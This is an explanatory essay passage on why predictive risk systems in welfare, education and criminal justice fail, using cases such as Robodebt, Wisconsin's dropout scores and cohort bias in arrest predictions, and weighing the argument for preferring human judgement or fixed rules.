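A perfect model scores 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only 1 − √0.8, or 11%, smaller than when guessing the average. If guessing the average were typically off by 0.70 grade points, the best model would be off by about 0.63.

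Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the poor results do not prove that lives are inherently unpredictable. The dataset had three times as many features as families, and the families were poorer and faced more uncertainty than most. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families, focusing on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. One girl had done better than predicted because of a strong social network outside her immediate family, which the survey had not recorded. Other errors came from events that happened after the survey, so it could not have recorded them.

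Some outcomes are easier to predict than others. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study that predicted the hourly wages of people in their 40s with an R² of 0.53, which reduces the typical error by 31%. They also cite highly accurate predictions of school dropout. They conclude that many life outcomes can be predicted better than chance, but that accuracy will probably be low with the data institutions usually have, especially for young and marginalised people. Simple models with a few variables often predict about as well as complicated ones.

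A weak prediction may be good enough for deciding whom to offer free tutoring, since a mistaken offer does little harm, but it would be a poor reason to detain someone.

### Robodebt

Some systems fail because of a much simpler limit. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave annual income. Unless people supplied payslips, sometimes from years earlier, the scheme divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. Robodebt was a calculation rule, not a trained model, and its calculation was correct only for people with steady earnings.

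Suppose someone earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost their job and correctly received benefits for the other 13. Averaging their annual income of A$26,000 gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the calculation would reduce their entitlement by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights without work. This would produce a debt of A$5,850, although the person owes nothing.

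The royal commission on Robodebt found in 2023 that the Department of Social Services had received internal legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that the proposed use of averaging was inconsistent with social security law. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was not valid, and in 2020 it agreed to repay about A$720 million.

The agency could easily have turned this limit into a condition of use. It would have averaged income only if payroll records showed equal pay in every fortnight, and otherwise an officer would have obtained the payslips before raising a debt. Officers had done much of this checking by hand before Robodebt. The scheme was meant to save that work, so a condition that prevented most of the harm would also have eliminated most of the savings.

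### Benefit-fraud models in Europe

Models trained to detect fraud have less obvious limits. Fraud depends on intent, which a claim form does not show. According to Coston, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions trained its model to predict whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, as a proxy for fraud. Someone who misread a question therefore counted the same as someone who lied. Independent investigations later found that the model's errors varied systematically with characteristics such as age and disability.

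The department could have known about the proxy from the start, because it appears in the definition of the target, but it needed a test to find the differences between groups. The proxy does little damage if staff respond to a flag by asking the claimant to correct the form, and much more if they suspend payments and start a fraud investigation.

Wang and colleagues describe how the Netherlands began using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud in 2013 and wrongly accused about 30,000 parents. Many of the decisions relied on incorrect data, but the parents had no effective way to challenge them. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned.

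Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model, called Smart Check, to select benefit applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw described the attempt in 2025. An early version wrongly flagged applicants with a foreign nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers gave some training records more weight, which largely removed the difference in tests on past cases. But in a live pilot in 2023, the adjusted model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and the city abandoned it before introducing it permanently. A deployer relying only on the tests on past cases would have missed this bias and approved the model.

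### Wisconsin's dropout scores

In Wisconsin, the evaluation came much later. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department gave schools a score for each pupil in grades 6 to 9, roughly ages 11 to 15. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* defines the score as a number from 0 to 100 representing the likelihood of graduating within four years of starting high school. Twice a year, schools received a list of pupils marked green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk of dropping out.

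According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the model used more than 40 facts about each pupil, but schools received no guidance on how to act on the scores and nobody recorded what they did. A red mark might have led to tutoring in one school and to lower expectations in another. Without a record, the state could not tell which responses helped.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system using nearly a decade of data. They found that it accurately sorted pupils by their risk of dropping out. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but they could not rule out that it had no effect.

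They also argued that schools could direct help just as efficiently without individual scores, by choosing pupils using only facts about their surroundings, such as their school and district. Suppose every pupil at one school has a dropout risk between 20% and 40%, and every pupil at another has a risk between 2% and 10%. If the state can afford to help as many pupils as the first school has, ranking pupils individually selects the same pupils as choosing the whole school. Wisconsin's schools are highly segregated, which makes dropout risk differ more between them. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that data about whole schools or districts gave equally reliable predictions there and a more practical way to improve graduation.

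A programme that chose whole schools would give no help to a pupil with serious problems at a successful school, unless a teacher noticed. But Perdomo and colleagues maintain that their argument holds even if individual predictions are highly accurate and effective help exists.

The department knew about some of the system's limits years before it withdrew the scores:

| When | Who knew | What they knew |
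|---|---|---|
| By 2016 | The department and a co-author of a paper on the system | How schools received and used the scores needed attention |
| 2021 | The department | False alarms were more common for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White pupils |
| 2023 | Perdomo and colleagues | The scores had no clearly demonstrated effect on graduation |

The first row draws on *Delivery of State-Provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016), which discusses how schools could make such systems more effective. *WI DPI and Midwest REL DEWS study* (Feathers, 2023), a public records request, quotes a July 2016 paper saying that the department had recently helped study how middle-school principals perceived and used the scores. The 2021 finding that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for White pupils comes from an internal analysis reported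 in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023).

In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin write that they did not learn of the state's risk scores until the second half of their junior year, about two years after the last grade in which the state scored pupils. A former student told The Markup that the labels made students of colour feel separated from others. A few interviews cannot show how common these experiences were, and the average effect on graduation could hide harm to some pupils.

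The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. It told school districts that it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students, and did not mention false alarms. According to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*, a record 92% of students graduated on time in 2024–25. This is weak evidence about the effect of withdrawing the scores, because most of those students were in grades 6 to 9 while the system was running. The first class to go through all four grades without scores will graduate around 2030.

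Early warnings may still help in other forms. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. It notes that such a system need not use machine learning, since a school could respond whenever a pupil's grades fall below a set level. A pupil can understand and dispute such a warning much more easily than a score based on 40 facts.

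### Arrest predictions across birth cohorts

A model can also become unreliable as one generation replaces another. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* with 1,057 people from a long-running study of Chicago neighbourhoods. They trained two models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to people born in the mid-1990s. One model used six risk factors, including self-control and family poverty, and the other used 35.

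| | Born 1979–1988 | Born mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|
| c-statistic, six risk factors | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| c-statistic, 35 risk factors | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Arrests relative to predictions, six risk factors | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Arrests relative to predictions, 35 risk factors | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The last two rows give the slope of a line through zero that relates actual arrests to predicted risk. The six-factor model's slope of 0.53 means that someone with a predicted risk of 40% had an actual risk of about 21%. That model overpredicted arrest by 89% (1/0.53 = 1.89), and the 35-factor model overpredicted it by 56%.

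Such errors change what a threshold means. Suppose a court supervises anyone with a predicted risk of at least 30%, which implies that it accepts up to 2.3 needless cases for each useful one. For the younger group, a prediction of 30% from the smaller model corresponds to an actual risk of 16%, or 5.3 needless cases for each useful one. The court's policy is therefore harsher for this group, although nobody decided to make it so.

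The overprediction appeared among Black, Latino and White participants, so racial differences do not explain it. Adding arrests at age 17 or 18 as a predictor reduced it, but the slopes for predicting later arrests were still only 0.60 and 0.74. Excluding drug arrests made almost no difference. An earlier analysis of the same data attributed the difference in arrests between the groups about equally to changes in crime and changes in policing.

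Adding a constant to every prediction, as in the correction for EuroSCORE, would not fully solve the problem because the risk factors had changed too. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group but a higher risk in the younger one. Montana and colleagues also trained models on the younger group. On average, only 53% of the people these models placed in the riskiest quarter were also placed there by the models trained on the older group. Some of that disagreement is probably due to chance, since two models trained on different small samples would disagree even if nothing had changed between generations.

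Before this test, Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) had warned in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* that algorithms trained on earlier generations might be poorly calibrated for later ones. The fall in crime since the early 1990s was also well known, and an agency could have compared its predictions with recent arrests at any time. Yet a tool can stay in use for a long time without an update. New York City did not update a pretrial tool developed in 2003 until 2020. That tool predicted whether defendants would miss court, so the Chicago results do not show that its predictions were wrong.

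Montana and colleagues recommend frequent updates. Sampson argues in Vital City that these are necessary but not enough, because models must also account for changes in what risk factors predict. Updates also lag, because a developer must wait until people turn 25 to learn who was arrested between 17 and 24. Even a model refitted every year would base its predictions for today's 17-year-olds on people who are now 25 or older. Predicting arrest over the next two years instead would shorten the delay.

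Montana and colleagues used a sample that represented young people in Chicago generally, not people the police had already arrested, and they call for similar tests on people who have been arrested. The error can also change direction. Many of the declines in arrests have since stopped or reversed, so a model fitted during the decline might now underestimate risk.

### The argument that some predictions should not be used

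Wang and colleagues doubt that better limits would have made these systems acceptable, though the cases themselves leave that possibility open. Their argument concerns "predictive optimization", in which a machine-learning model predicts an individual's future outcome and someone uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. This covers COMPAS and the Wisconsin scores, as well as predictions of who will repay a loan or do well in a job, but not Robodebt, which applied a fixed rule.

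Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight consequential ones to study. They identified seven objections and concluded that each applied to all eight. The table lists the objections with examples from the paper. The last column covers how far a condition of use could help with each objection.

| Objection | Example | What a condition of use could do |
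|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A pupil may be likely to leave school only because of a move to another city | Require evidence that the planned help works for the people selected |
| The target differs from the real aim | A model predicts rearrest because nobody can observe all crime | Restrict the use, though no check on arrests can reveal unrecorded crime |
| The training data differ from the place of use | Violent rearrest is over ten times rarer in some areas than in a tool's training data | Require a local comparison and recalibration |
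| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two facts nearly matches COMPAS, which has access to 137 | Set a minimum accuracy, which may rule out the model |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS has different false positive rates for Black and White defendants | Limit one kind of difference, but not every kind |
| People cannot contest errors | Parents in the Dutch fraud case had no recourse | Require an explanation and a review, which takes staff time |
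| People change their behaviour to suit the model | Job applicants fill their CVs with keywords | Exclude inputs that are easy to manipulate |

The objection about unequal errors has a mathematical basis. Suppose a model flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested in each of two groups of 1,000, and 60% of its flags are correct in both. In the first group, 500 people will be rearrested, so the model flags 300 of them and 200 others. Its false positive rate is 40%, because it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who will not be rearrested. In the second group, 300 people will be rearrested, so the model flags 180 of them and 120 others, and its false positive rate is 120/700, or about 17%.

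Unless the predictions are perfect, no threshold here can give the groups equal sensitivity, equal false positive rates and equally reliable flags. The choice between these kinds of fairness is political, and Wang and colleagues object that developers rarely explain it or involve the people affected. But the same limit applies to a judge who predicts unaided, so it is not in itself a reason to prefer the judge.

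Wang and colleagues call these systems "presumptively illegitimate" but do not propose a complete ban. They mean that developers and deployers must justify a system before using it, and they offer 27 questions for them to answer. They accept that using predictions to target holiday advertisements is less objectionable because the stakes are low. Their 2024 version states the thesis differently, saying that the concerns cause predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms".

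Eight cases are a narrow basis for a general presumption, especially since they were chosen partly for their severe consequences. The evidence is also uneven. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, the support for all seven objections is partial or circumstantial. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to a lack of transparency and research rather than to weak objections. Missing evidence is a good reason to demand more information from the developer, but it does not show that the tool is harmful.

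The table also suggests that the objections need different responses. An agency can correct a mismatch between places by collecting local data, just as the general practice could count its admissions. But no rule limiting the model's use, for example to certain ages or locations, will reveal unrecorded crimes or make a young person's future more predictable. If these are the main problems, the agency should reconsider whether to use individual predictions at all.

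### Human judgement as the alternative

Defenders of risk scores reply that abandoning them would leave the decisions to people, who also make mistakes and are harder to audit. Research since the 1950s, including studies of judges and probation officers, suggests that statistical predictions are often more accurate than expert ones based on the same information. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement can be inconsistent, biased and costly. Montana and colleagues do not reject risk tools, because judges too may have outdated ideas about young people.

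The point about auditing is the more persuasive part of this reply. A researcher can change one fact in each of 10,000 records and see how a model's scores change. A judge could not reliably decide the same cases again with one fact changed, and may not know which facts influenced a decision. Wang and colleagues concede that the formal structure of these systems makes discrimination easier to see. The investigation of COMPAS, for example, revealed differences in error rates that could have gone unnoticed across thousands of separate judgements.

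Models are easier to audit than people only when outsiders can get information about them, so a court that buys a secret model may find it no easier to audit than its judges. Wang and colleagues note that even experts cannot fully understand COMPAS's models, partly because its developer discloses so little. Outsiders learned of the Wisconsin department's 2021 analysis only after a journalist requested the records.

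Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. In the Dane County trial, showing the judge a score and recommendation did not significantly reduce the judge's errors. A more accurate score may therefore not lead to better decisions, although the trial involved only one judge and its result may not hold in other courts.

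Different judges often make different mistakes, which is unfair to defendants with similar cases but gives some of them a chance of a better decision. A widely used model, by contrast, repeats the same mistake everywhere, and Montana and colleagues point out that one tool can make millions more judgements than a person. A single correction can also fix the model everywhere, provided that someone finds the fault and has the authority to act.

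The reply is more convincing when the decision requires a prediction. A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant who might flee has to estimate that risk somehow, so banning the score replaces it with the judge's own unrecorded prediction. Even then, the court could reduce the need for detention by helping defendants attend their hearings. A school, by contrast, can offer tutoring to everyone who is failing a course without estimating each pupil's chance of graduating.

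Among other alternatives, Wang and colleagues suggest that a college could admit applicants by lottery from those who meet a minimum standard, rather than pretend it can tell which of them will do best. They consider lotteries less suitable for bail, where people in the same situation have a stronger claim to the same treatment. An agency could also use fixed categories, though organised groups may lobby for categories that favour them.

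They illustrate the case for fixed categories with an invented US state that replaces its minimum driving age of 16 with a predicted accident risk. Accidents fall at first, but families can no longer plan for when a teenager can drive, and teenagers who are refused a licence cannot find out why. Some families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their scores. An age limit is a cruder guide to who will drive safely, and it keeps some careful 15-year-olds off the road. But a teenager knows the rule in advance, and can use a birth certificate to prove that an official misapplied it.
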